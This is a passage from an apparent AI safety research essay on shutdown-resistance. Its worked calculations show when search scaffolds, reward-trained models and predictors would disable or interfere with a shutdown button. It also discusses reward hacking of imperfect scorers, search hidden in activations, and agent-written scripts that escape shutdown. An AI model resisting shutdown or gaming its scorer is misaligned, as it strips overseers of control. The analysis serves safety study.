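| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The score depends on the result, whether or not the planner touched the button. |

The scaffold also never picks an action when another has a higher score, as Thornley assumes. If all three of his actions are on its list, it will therefore choose Prevent whenever it expects carrying on to score higher than stopping. A tie would not make it safe, because the code still has to pick an action. If it takes the first of the tied options, the order of the list determines what happens to the button.

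The ranking is complete only over the options that the scaffold has scored. An option that the model never proposed is unranked, but this isn't a lasting preferential gap, because the scaffold would score the option as soon as the model proposed it.

Real search programs differ from this simple design, sometimes in ways that break a condition. The post's loop may not fully satisfy Backward Induction, because its predictor learned from other agents' records and may forecast what those agents would do next rather than what the planner would do. Thornley allows the forecasts to be wrong, but they should be forecasts of the agent's own choices. The planner will still choose Prevent if carrying on as those agents did looks better than stopping.

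The way a model judges options can break Option Set Independence. Tree of Thoughts can score each state separately, but for tasks such as creative writing it can instead show the model several candidates at once and ask for a vote. Adding a candidate can then change the model's verdict on the others. Comparing them in pairs does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a scaffold asks a model to compare each pair ten times and adds up the votes:

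- Leave beats Prevent by 6 votes to 4.
- Leave beats Cause by 6 votes to 4.
- Prevent beats Cause by 9 votes to 1.

If only Leave and Prevent are available, the scaffold picks Leave. With all three available, Prevent gets 13 votes, Leave 12 and Cause 5, so it picks Prevent. This change breaks a condition of the theorems, but the scaffold still interferes with the button. Pairwise judgments can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which would break Transitivity.

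RAP can break Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation without anyone intending it. Its reward can include the probability that the model gives to an action, so the score depends partly on the action itself. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) writes RAP's reward as a weighted product:

$$r = r_1^{\alpha} \cdot r_2^{1-\alpha}.$$

Let $r_1$ be the action's probability under the model and $r_2$ its progress towards the goal. Suppose Leave has a probability of 0.5 and a progress score of 0.5, while Prevent has a probability of 0.05 and a progress score of 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.5$, Leave scores 0.5 and Prevent about 0.21, so the planner leaves the button alone. With $\alpha = 0.1$, Leave still scores 0.5 but Prevent scores about 0.67. The planner now interferes with the button, even though the model is the same, because the programmer gave the model's probabilities less weight.

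Better Chances can fail when the scaffold picks its final plan. Hao and colleagues found that taking the path from the highest-scoring round often worked best. In a setting with chance events, this rule would judge a plan by its luckiest simulation. After enough simulations, both leaving the button alone and preventing a press would have produced a run in which nobody pressed it. The two plans could then tie, so the planner would have no reason to interfere. But a planner using this rule could ignore a large chance of disaster, which makes the rule a poor safety measure.

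A programmer could instead break a condition on purpose by subtracting a penalty $c$ from any action that interferes with the button. Let $u$ be the expected score for carrying on and $v$ the expected score for shutting down. Prevent reduces the chance of a press from $g$ to $f$, so its advantage over Leave is

$$(g-f)(u-v) - c.$$

If Prevent cuts the chance of the shutdown button being pressed by 40 percentage points and carrying on is worth 10 more than stopping, Prevent gains 4, so a penalty of 5 is enough to deter it. If carrying on is worth 20 more, Prevent gains 8 and the penalty is too small. Thornley's worry that a trained aversion could be too weak also applies to a hand-written penalty.

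The penalty also needs code that detects interference. A rule might detect a command that kills the stop process but miss an email persuading the operator to go home early. The search would then tend to select the email. Soares and colleagues expected this kind of failure from penalties on manipulation.

### What the search can miss, and what it can exploit

The theorems assume that Prevent is available, but a scaffold can select it only if the model proposes it. Suppose the model suggests disabling the button in 1% of independent samples. The chance that at least one of $N$ candidates suggests it is $1 - 0.99^N$, or about 8% for eight candidates and 92% for 250. A model that rarely proposes interference may therefore be fairly safe when the scaffold samples a few candidates but much less safe when it samples hundreds.

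A limited search depth can also keep the planner from finding reasons to interfere with the button. If interfering sets the planner back at first and helps only after the point where the search stops, the scaffold counts only the setback, so a shallow planner behaves somewhat like an impatient agent. A judge can partly make up for this by estimating how promising an unfinished path is, although Hao and colleagues note that the model's probability for an action is a less reliable guide when the goal is far away. Developers who extend the search to make the planner more useful also give it more opportunity to find ways of influencing the button that set it back at first.

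Model judges are noisy as well. When Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score passages of writing from 1 to 10, five scores for the same passage had an average standard deviation of about 0.56. If the errors follow a bell curve and a scaffold scores 100 equally good passages once each, the winner will seem about 1.4 points better than it is. Averaging five scores per passage reduces this to about 0.6 points. More scores won't help if the judge consistently overrates a certain type of passage, because selection will still favour that type.

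Selection becomes dangerous when a candidate can get a high score without doing what the scorer was supposed to measure. If one in a hundred of the model's repairs caused the test software to report a higher score than any genuine repair can get, best-of-8 would pick such a repair about 8% of the time, and best-of-250 about 92% of the time. The model would produce these repairs at the same rate in both cases, but the larger search would make choosing one the planner's usual behaviour.

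Zhou and colleagues' programming experiment used an imperfect scorer. For each problem, a language model wrote a small set of tests, and LATS chose the program that passed the largest share of them. With GPT-3.5, the chosen program failed the real tests on 16.2% of HumanEval problems. This figure does not separate cases where a weak test led the search to choose a wrong program from cases where the search never found a right one. In a separate experiment on the Wikipedia questions, removing the model's score from LATS cut its accuracy from 63% to 37%, so most of the benefit of the search depended on a useful scorer.

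A predictor can also be wrong about actions that the planner never takes. The comment on *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The predictor wrongly predicts that taking the ten will yield nothing, so the agent always takes the five and never discovers the mistake. Similarly, if the predictor wrongly predicted disaster from leaving the shutdown button alone, the agent would always interfere with the button and never find out what happens when it doesn't. The standard solution is to train the predictor while the agent tries all its actions at random. Some of those random actions would interfere with the shutdown button, so developers would need a setting where that could do no harm.

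### Does a goal written in plain language make the planner safer?

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more optimistic about scaffolds. In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, they argue that "language agents" greatly reduce the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. These agents store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text, and a scaffold calls a language model to turn that text into action. For example, the residents of Smallville, a simulated town, record their experiences and plan their days in text. One resident who wanted to run in a local election spent the day asking his neighbours for their votes.

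They argue mainly by comparing language agents with agents that learn a goal from rewards. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the brick over instead. In another, an agent learned to open chests where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it kept collecting them as if they were a goal in themselves. A language agent could read "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", or learn that keys are useful only for opening chests. Its common sense should then produce a suitable plan, and people could read that plan before the agent acted on it.

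To estimate the effect, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of about a 10% chance of such a catastrophe if artificial general intelligence arrives. He reaches it by multiplying four probabilities:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10.$$

They think language agents make the first and third steps "very substantially" less likely and the second moderately less likely. If "very substantially" means a 90% reduction and "moderately" means 50%, the total falls to about 0.05%. If they mean 50% and 25%, it falls to about 1.9%. These results differ by a factor of nearly 40, so the total depends mostly on how we translate the words into numbers.

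They also consider whether the language model might secretly pursue its own goals. They think this would be difficult because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, its weights don't change while the agent runs, and anything it stored for later would be in readable memory. A commenter replied that training on long tasks effectively teaches a model that it is part of an agent, and that developers would want separate models trained for such work. The model could then learn goals that generalise badly, which would bring back the problem language agents were supposed to avoid.

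Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that a model trained to act on its own is a different system from the one they defended, and that they only needed to show that some ways of building a language agent are safer. The commenter agreed that developers could build agents in these ways but doubted that they would, since models trained to act on their own might be more useful or profitable. This doubt affects Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's probability estimate, which assumes that language agents will be widespread. It is stronger now that developers train models on agentic tasks.

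Even without such training, a clear goal can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that perfectly understands a request to organise a Valentine's Day party can still expect a better party if it keeps running. The Lego example shows that plain language can prevent a misunderstanding about the goal, but the First Theorem doesn't depend on one.

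Plain language may help more for stating limits. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest adding constraints such as "Do not harm humans", and an operator could also add "Do not interfere with attempts to stop you". An agent that followed the second instruction would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. A language model might classify persuading the operator to go home as interference, which a hand-written rule could miss.

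How well this works depends on what the scaffold does with the model's plans. In Smallville, the scaffold prompts the model for a plan and carries it out, so a model that usually follows the constraint will usually produce an acceptable plan. If a maximizing wrapper instead collects hundreds of plans and carries out the one with the highest score, it will break the constraint whenever the judge scores even one plan that breaks it above all the others.

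## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to search for itself?

A search program does not change the language model inside it. If the program finds a good plan, developers can train the model on that plan so that it later produces similar plans with less searching. Developers can also skip the search program and reward the model whenever one of its own attempts succeeds. Both methods change the model's weights so that it does work the search program would otherwise do, but they may teach it different things.

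### Training a model to imitate a search program

The best-known example of imitation is AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind RAP. For any position, the network gives a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

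1. Before each move, the program runs a tree search, using the network's probabilities and predictions as a guide.
2. The search visits strong moves more often than weak ones. The share of visits gives each move a new probability $\pi(a)$, which is usually a better guide than $p(a)$.
3. When the game ends with result $z$, the training software adjusts the weights to bring $p$ closer to $\pi$ and $v$ closer to $z$.
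4. The improved network guides the next searches, which then find better moves.

Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, step 3 minimises

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a).$$

If the network gives a move a 10% probability and the search spends 60% of its visits on that move, training pushes the network's probability towards 60%. The search's result in one position then becomes the network's first guess in similar positions.

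Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero started from completely random play and went on to win 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated a human champion. With search, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, which *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts more than 1,500 points above the best human players. The network had learned a great deal from past searches, but when it played its most probable move without looking ahead, its rating was only about 3,055. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind should win roughly one game in 200,000.

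Language models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Feng and colleagues used tree search to help train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on grade-school arithmetic problems. Training raised the model's accuracy without search from 41.4% to 47.9%. The original model had scored 51.9% with search, so training recovered a little over half of what search had added. Search still helped after training, raising accuracy to 56.5% with the retrained model and a retrained scorer.

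### Copying the answer or copying the search

AlphaGo Zero's network learned which moves the search favoured, without learning to carry out the search. Xiang and colleagues argue that ordinary text gives language models a similarly incomplete education. Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that rotates around a set of points. The solution takes a few sentences and requires no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Many tried standard tools that led nowhere. The published solution leaves out these dead ends, so a model that trains on it sees

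$$q \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a),$$

where $q$ is the question, the $s_i$ are the steps of the finished solution and $a$ is the answer. The process that produced the solution was closer to

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a),$$

where the $z_i$ are the attempts, checks and changes of direction that nobody wrote down. Xiang and colleagues call the missing part a "Meta Chain-of-Thought", or Meta-CoT, and propose training models to write it out.

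Lehnert and colleagues' clearest evidence that writing out a search helps a model comes from mazes. They trained some models to output only the route through a maze, and others to write out a run of A*, a classic search algorithm, before giving the route. A* repeatedly extends the path with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining, and the written version listed each position with both of these numbers. On small mazes, the route-only model did about as well as the smaller models that wrote out their search, but it fell further behind as the mazes grew. The models that wrote out their search were imitating an algorithm people had chosen, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone would teach a model to search this way.

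Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, compared several ways of teaching an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to search. For grid navigation, they trained it on 10 × 10 grids and then also tested it on 20 × 20 grids. Their own method, TSLM, trains the model on whole search trees and adds markers for promising branches, dead ends and goals. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Training method | 10 × 10 grids | 20 × 20 grids | Game of 24 | Grade-school maths |
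|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate correct solutions | 78.2 | 33.0 | 17.0 | 55.8 |
| Imitate whole search traces | 99.7 | 81.1 | 47.0 | 55.9 |
| Imitate marked search trees (TSLM) | 100 | 91.5 | 100 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 60.8 |
| Imitate correct solutions, then run Tree of Thoughts | 95.0 | 42.7 | 32.0 | 62.3 |

On larger grids, the success rate fell by more than half for the model that imitated solutions and by about a fifth for the model that imitated the search. Tree of Thoughts also did badly on the larger grids, even though Kim and colleagues counted it as successful if any of its first 100 finished paths was right. Its search program could explore more paths, but it still depended on a model that had learned only solutions.

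The advantage did not extend to grade-school maths, where imitating search traces was no better than imitating solutions. TSLM also leaves some of the search to a scaffold, which reads the model's markers and makes a separate call to the model for each promising branch.

A model can also lose a procedure it once wrote out. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained small transformers to track the state of a simple machine, such as a running total that wraps round like a clock, through up to 25 steps. The models first wrote down every intermediate state. The researchers then removed these states from the training text one at a time, until the models could give the final state directly. The models became faster, but their accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as they wrote less. Some had found shortcuts that fitted the training inputs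 but generalised worse than the step-by-step method.

Search can therefore move from a program to the chain of thought and then into the activations, taking less compute and becoming harder to observe. A model that once wrote out three possible repairs might later give just one immediately. An operator who saw only that repair could not tell whether the model had compared it with others.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz and colleagues tested a program's search and a model's own search in the same games. They first trained a model to keep track of a board and make legal moves. For external planning, a program ran Monte Carlo tree search and used the model to predict and evaluate positions. For internal planning, they trained the model to write a search tree as ordinary text and then choose a move. Both kinds of search made the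 model a stronger player. Xiang and colleagues note that internal planning also improved when the model had room to write a larger tree, much as a search program improves with more rounds.

Together, these experiments show that a language model can learn a search procedure and use it on problems larger than those it trained on, but people supplied the procedure in each experiment. The more important question for reasoning models is whether a model can learn one when rewarded only for reaching the right answer.

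### Rewarding only the outcome

Before it settled on outcome rewards for R1, DeepSeek tried to imitate AlphaGo Zero. Its researchers broke answers into steps, ran tree search over them with a learned scorer, and planned to improve the model and the scorer in turn. They gave up for two main reasons. First, a sentence can continue in far more ways than a chess position, and when they limited the number of branches, the search tended to settle on mediocre answers. Second, the search depended heavily on the scorer, and they found it hard to train one that judged half-finished reasoning well. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the R1 team found step-by-step scorers of almost no use in reinforcement learning and prone to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

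Training with outcome rewards doesn't require a scorer for unfinished work. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in the standard reinforcement learning framework, where the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token. Writing "this gives 3, which is wrong" therefore puts the model in a new state, and training can make it more likely to try something else from there.

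A common training method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair the median function and two of them pass the tests. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The training software then raises the probability of every token in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones.

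This procedure makes checking a result, abandoning a bad idea and trying a second method more common if they tend to come before a pass, even though it contains no reference to search. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these behaviours arise without any outside program prompting the model to reflect on its work.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This probably explains the poor grid results. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, imitation gave the model a correct path for every training grid, whereas reinforcement learning could use only the paths the model found itself.

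Giving every token in an attempt the same credit is also crude, because a passing attempt may contain useless digressions. Hou and colleagues used tree search to give credit more precisely. Their program samples several attempts, finds the tokens about which the model was least certain, and generates new endings from those points. The value $V(s)$ of a step $s$ is the share of attempts passing through it that end correctly. Before an adjustment for steps that many attempts share, its reward is

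$$R(s) = [V(s) - V(\text{root})] + [V(s) - V(\text{parent})].$$

Suppose 25% of all attempts at the median function pass. Of those that first consider lists of even length, 50% pass, and of those that then decide to average the middle elements, 75% pass. The decision to average gets a reward of $(0.75 - 0.25) + (0.75 - 0.50) = 0.75$. A good step can therefore earn credit even if the attempt fails.

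A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 36.0% across six mathematics and coding benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 41.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 44.5% after reinforcement learning with tree search. No outside search was used during these tests. A search program can therefore shape a model during training and be absent when people use it, so inspecting the deployed scaffold would not reveal it.

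It is less clear how much of the search behavior in real reasoning models comes from outcome rewards. Xiang and colleagues found backtracking, repetition and abrupt changes of direction in the mathematical reasoning of OpenAI's o1, and many self-checks in DeepSeek-R1's. On the easiest problems in one benchmark, the o1 models' output was about as long as the human solutions. On harder problems it was far longer, while other models' output stayed close to human length. Xiang and colleagues suspect that o1 was trained on examples of search early on. If they are right, its developers combined imitation with outcome rewards, and o1's reasoning does not show which of the two methods taught the model to backtrack.

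### A proof that outcome rewards can produce search

Theory can separate the two, because a mathematician can specify a model that has never seen an example of search. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a small transformer that has to find a hidden goal in a tree. Every branching point has $k$ children, and the goal is at the end of one branch. The transformer starts at the root and can move down to a child or back up. It sees only where it is and whether that place is a branching point, a dead end or the goal. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward. An illegal move, such as trying the same child twice from the same point, ends the attempt.

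A natural solution is depth-first search, which means following one branch to its end, backing up to the nearest point with an untried child, and continuing from there. Yang and colleagues show that two attention heads are enough to do this. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that looks up relevant items in the preceding text, or here in the record of past moves.)

- **Head 1** looks up what the agent has already tried at its current location and lowers the scores of those moves.
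- **Head 2** reads the label of the current location. At a dead end it raises the score for going up, and at a branching point it lowers that score.

To illustrate how the heads work together with invented numbers, suppose the agent is at a point with three children. Head 2 gives each child a score of 1 and going up a score of −3, while Head 1 subtracts 10 from any child that the agent has tried. After two failures, the untried child has a score of 1, going up has −3 and the other two children have −9. When the model converts these scores into probabilities, it picks the untried child about 98% of the time. If that fails too, all three children have a score of −9 and the agent goes up about 99% of the time, so it backtracks without a separate rule to detect that every child has been tried.

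The harder part of the proof shows that training finds this solution. The agent is never shown a successful search, and its weights start at zero, so it first moves at random. In the first stage, it trains on trees of depth 1, where every child of the root is either the goal or a dead end. It learns to leave dead ends and avoid repeating itself. But these trees never require it to back out of a branching point whose children have all failed, so it doesn't learn to do so, and its chance of success on a tree of depth $l$ is still at most proportional to $1/k^{l-1}$.

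In the second stage, the model trains on trees of depth 2, which do require that skill. Afterwards it finds the goal with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, for a chosen small $\epsilon$, in trees of any depth up to the limit fixed at the start. In simulations with three children per branching point, agents trained on the two shallow depths behaved as the theory predicts on trees up to depth 4. The agents had never trained on the deeper trees, so they could not have relied on memorised routes.

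The proof's setting is much simpler than language. Every location, move and label has its own direction in the network's internal space, so the agent can't confuse them. The proof fixes most of the attention weights at zero and, in its second stage, freezes all but one of the trainable matrices. It also uses a convenient order of training. The proof shows that outcome rewards can create a general search procedure, but not how often they do so in a large language model.

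An agent can search without maximizing. The depth-first agent, for example, stops at the first goal it finds. It distinguishes goals from dead ends, but unlike a maximizing wrapper, it never collects several successes and picks the best one. A reasoning model that tries repairs until one passes the tests may search in the same way.

Reducing the reward slightly with each extra step brings the agent closer to maximizing. Yang and colleagues prove that when the goal is more likely to be under some branches than others, the best policy for this reward tries branches from most to least likely, which minimises the expected length of the search. In their simulations, the agent learned this order from rewards alone.

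The agent can also undo any step by going back up the tree. Similarly, a model can write down an idea in its chain of thought and then reject it, which only takes extra text. An agent that searches by running commands may not be able to undo them, the same problem that made LATS risky to use with a real shutdown button.

### Does training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what the base model could already do. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), backtracking and checking already appear in base models. Training might therefore only make a model use them more often, an effect known as sharpening the base distribution.

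The main test uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, which follows the same formula as for best-of-N. Take two invented problems. A base model solves one in 2% of attempts and the other in 1%. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and the second never:

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5% | 96% |
| After training | 30% | 50% |

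The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model solves more problems if someone can check 256 answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a study known as Limit-of-RLVR, which found this kind of pattern in real models. Standard training often raised pass@1, but for large $k$ it failed to widen the range of problems the model could solve and sometimes narrowed it. This happens because GRPO, as noted earlier, learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

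Other researchers have tried to get the same benefits without training. Karan and Du sampled whole answers from a sharpened version of the base distribution,

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then $\alpha = 4$ changes them to about 87%, 11% and 2%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* notes that sampling this way came close to GRPO on 500 mathematics problems. Later work found that best-of-N recovers most of its gains, and that sharpening can make majority voting less accurate. On these problems, then, an outside procedure that needs no training can do much of what reinforcement learning does.

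The argument that reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities depends partly on the choice of training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a good sequence of problems can take a model past the limits of its base distribution. Yang and colleagues' proof shows why the order matters. With three children per branching point, an agent that moves at random goes straight to the goal one time in 4 at depth 1, but only one time in 256 at depth 4. Shallow trees give the agent successes to learn from, and what it learns lets it succeed on deeper trees.

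The two sides may disagree more about wording than substance. The random agent could search only after training, but one could also say that training only sharpened its distribution, since the agent already gave every legal route through the tree some small probability. Something similar may be true of a language model on long tasks. If a task requires 20 correct decisions and the base model makes each with probability 50%, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising each probability to 95% brings success to 36%. The base model could already make each decision correctly some of the time, but no practical amount of sampling would have produced all 20 in one attempt.

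*What RL Brings to Reasoning* treats the question as still open in October 2026. Sharpening explains much of the improvement on short mathematics problems. It is a less useful description of long tasks and well-ordered training, where a model can go from almost never completing a procedure to completing it routinely.

Even if training only sharpens the model's existing distribution of answers, that is limited reassurance about shutdown. Raising a distribution to a power greater than 1 makes rare answers rarer, so a plan to disable the shutdown button that appears in 1% of samples would almost never appear. Reinforcement learning could make the same plan common if the runs that contained it scored better than the others.

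### How much of the search do scaffolds still do?

A trained model that searches in its own text still runs inside a scaffold, and in 2026 the scaffold can make a large difference to its results. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games. As Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, explains, an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

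| Harness | What it keeps between requests | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning state, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. As ARC Prize describes them, neither generates possible moves, scores them or chooses among them. ARC Prize also observed Astra using its own shorthand to turn the games into compact sets of logical rules, and the model did any planning over those rules.

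OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that kept the model's past reasoning and condensed long histories. A model that loses its reasoning between moves may have to work out the same rules again, or may repeat a failed plan because it has no record of why the plan failed. Head 1 in Yang and colleagues' small transformer also depends on a record of past moves. If a scaffold deleted that record, the agent could not continue its depth-first search, even though its weights still contained the procedure.

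According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". Perhaps it searched by making moves in the game and seeing what happened, or perhaps its weights already made good moves likely. We can't tell which from the score alone, so a model with low reasoning effort may still be planning.

Other scaffolds run many attempts and combine them, but a model may control this process too. An orchestrator is a model that divides up a task, gives the parts to other model calls and selects which results to use. Best-of-8 always samples eight repairs, whereas an orchestrator might request three, detect a shared mistake, and request two more with different instructions. If developers reward it for the final outcome, training will shape how widely it searches, when it stops and what it accepts.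 The scaffold's records would still show the separate attempts, but its code would not contain the rule for choosing among them.

A model with access to a computer can also write a search program. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to speed up a slow function. The agent writes a script that generates 500 versions, discards those that fail the tests, times the rest and keeps the fastest. The script is a maximizing wrapper as simple as one a developer would write, but the trained model chose the script's objective. If that objective scores only speed, the script will keep the fastest version even if it uses ten times as much memory and the user would have objected.

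This script does not threaten the shutdown button, because none of the function versions it compares affects the button. The risk would be greater if the model wrote a planner for its own commands and scored each plan by the number of tasks it expected to finish. A plan that kept the agent running could then score highest, as it could in a hand-built planner and for the same reason. An operator could at least read the objective in the code, which is much easier than finding one in the weights. But removing the maximizing line from the developers' scaffold would not remove the risk, since the model could write its own.

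A shutdown button also has to stop the script. If the button only ends calls to the model, a search the model has already launched can keep running, with an objective no person wrote.

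## Does a trained model end up choosing what the search program would have chosen?

A search program selects among candidates when it makes a decision, while reinforcement learning selects among attempts during training. If both select for the same reward, the trained model might make the same choices as the program, including the choice about its shutdown button. We can use a small game to calculate when that happens.

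### The Shutdown Game

A post on an AI safety forum describes a player that tries to get a high score in an Atari game. In 1% of games, a supervisor presses a shutdown button, which stops the player and sets its reward to 0. The player can disconnect the button while making any other move, so disconnecting doesn't use up a move. A player that maximizes reward will therefore disconnect the button as soon as possible.

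Suppose the reward is 1 in any game that the supervisor doesn't stop, and the base distribution gives disconnecting a probability of 0.001. Disconnecting then always earns 1, and leaving the button alone earns 0.99 on average. The probabilities of disconnecting below are illustrative calculations from these assumptions, not experimental results.

The player in the post works like a decision transformer, taking whatever action its model predicts for a game that ended in success. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it disconnects the button is

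$$P(\text{disconnect} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.99} \approx 0.00101.$$

This is barely more than the base probability. Most games succeed with the button connected, so success is very weak evidence that the player disconnected it. The post concludes that an agent built this way can play well without learning to resist shutdown.

According to the post, this result depends entirely on the training data. It also depends on what counts as success. Suppose disconnecting the button once keeps it off for 1,000 games, and developers condition the predictor on winning all of them. A player that leaves the button connected has only a 0.004% chance of winning all 1,000, and the same formula now gives disconnecting a probability of 96%.

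The predictor's restraint in the single game comes from a weakness in how it handles chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a game with two gambles and a third action that always pays 1. Models that imitate successful games can fail to choose the safe action even with unlimited data, because those games include gambles that happened to pay off. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that conditioning on success in an environment with chance events also assumes those events turn out well. In the Shutdown Game, the chance event is whether the supervisor presses the button, so the predictor in effect assumes the supervisor won't. Developers who fixed this weakness to make the agent better at risky tasks would also make it more responsive to the benefit of disconnecting.

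### Best-of-N with a good scorer and a noisy one

A search program built around the base model samples $N$ actions and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Disconnecting the button scores 1 and leaving it alone scores 0.99, so the program disconnects the button whenever at least one sampled action does. This happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$, which is about 1% for 10 actions, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

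The result is very different if the program plays each candidate once and scores it by the outcome. About 99% of the candidates that leave the button alone also score 1, so they tie with any candidate that disconnects it. If the program picks randomly among the tied candidates, its chance of disconnecting the button approaches 0.101% as $N$ grows, the same as the conditioned predictor's.

A less noisy scorer, which developers normally want, removes this protection. If the program plays each candidate 1,000 times and keeps one with a perfect record, few candidates that leave the button alone will qualify. With enough candidates, the program disconnects the button about 96% of the time.

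### What a KL penalty allows

The training objective in reinforcement learning averages reward over many games, so it reflects the advantage of disconnecting the button despite luck in individual games. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always disconnects the button, because it puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

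A KL penalty makes the model pay for moving away from its base distribution $\pi_0$. If $r(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$, training now tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

To find the best policy, define a new distribution that multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

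where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives $r(a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting that into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*].$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

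In the Shutdown Game, the odds of disconnecting are therefore

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\; e^{0.01/\beta}.$$

The model disconnects the button in about 0.27% of games when $\beta = 0.01$ and about 96% when $\beta = 0.001$. The rate is 50% when $\beta$ is about 0.00145.

We can also understand this threshold as the value of $\beta$ at which the penalty for disconnecting equals the gain. Moving all the probability to an action that started at 0.001 gives a KL divergence of $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. At $\beta = 0.00145$, the penalty is therefore about 0.01, which is what disconnecting gains in one game. If disconnecting once protects the player for 1,000 games, the gain rises to 10 but the KL divergence stays the same, so the threshold rises to about 1.45. A $\beta$ well above the one-game threshold can then still be too small to prevent disconnecting.

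The KL penalty may not be what limits how far a real model moves from its starting point. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) calls the KL term optional in training with verifiable rewards. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training when the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit. In that case, the length of training largely determines how far the model moves, as $\beta$ does in the formula.

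### Where the choosing happens matters less than how

Here are the results for a single game together:

| How the player chooses | Chance of disconnecting |
|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% |
| Predictor conditioned on success | 0.101% |
| Best-of-N, each candidate played once | at most 0.101% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.27% |
| Best-of-10, scored by expected reward | 1% |
| Best-of-100, scored by expected reward | 9.5% |
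| Best-of-1,000, scored by expected reward | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.001$ | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 100% |

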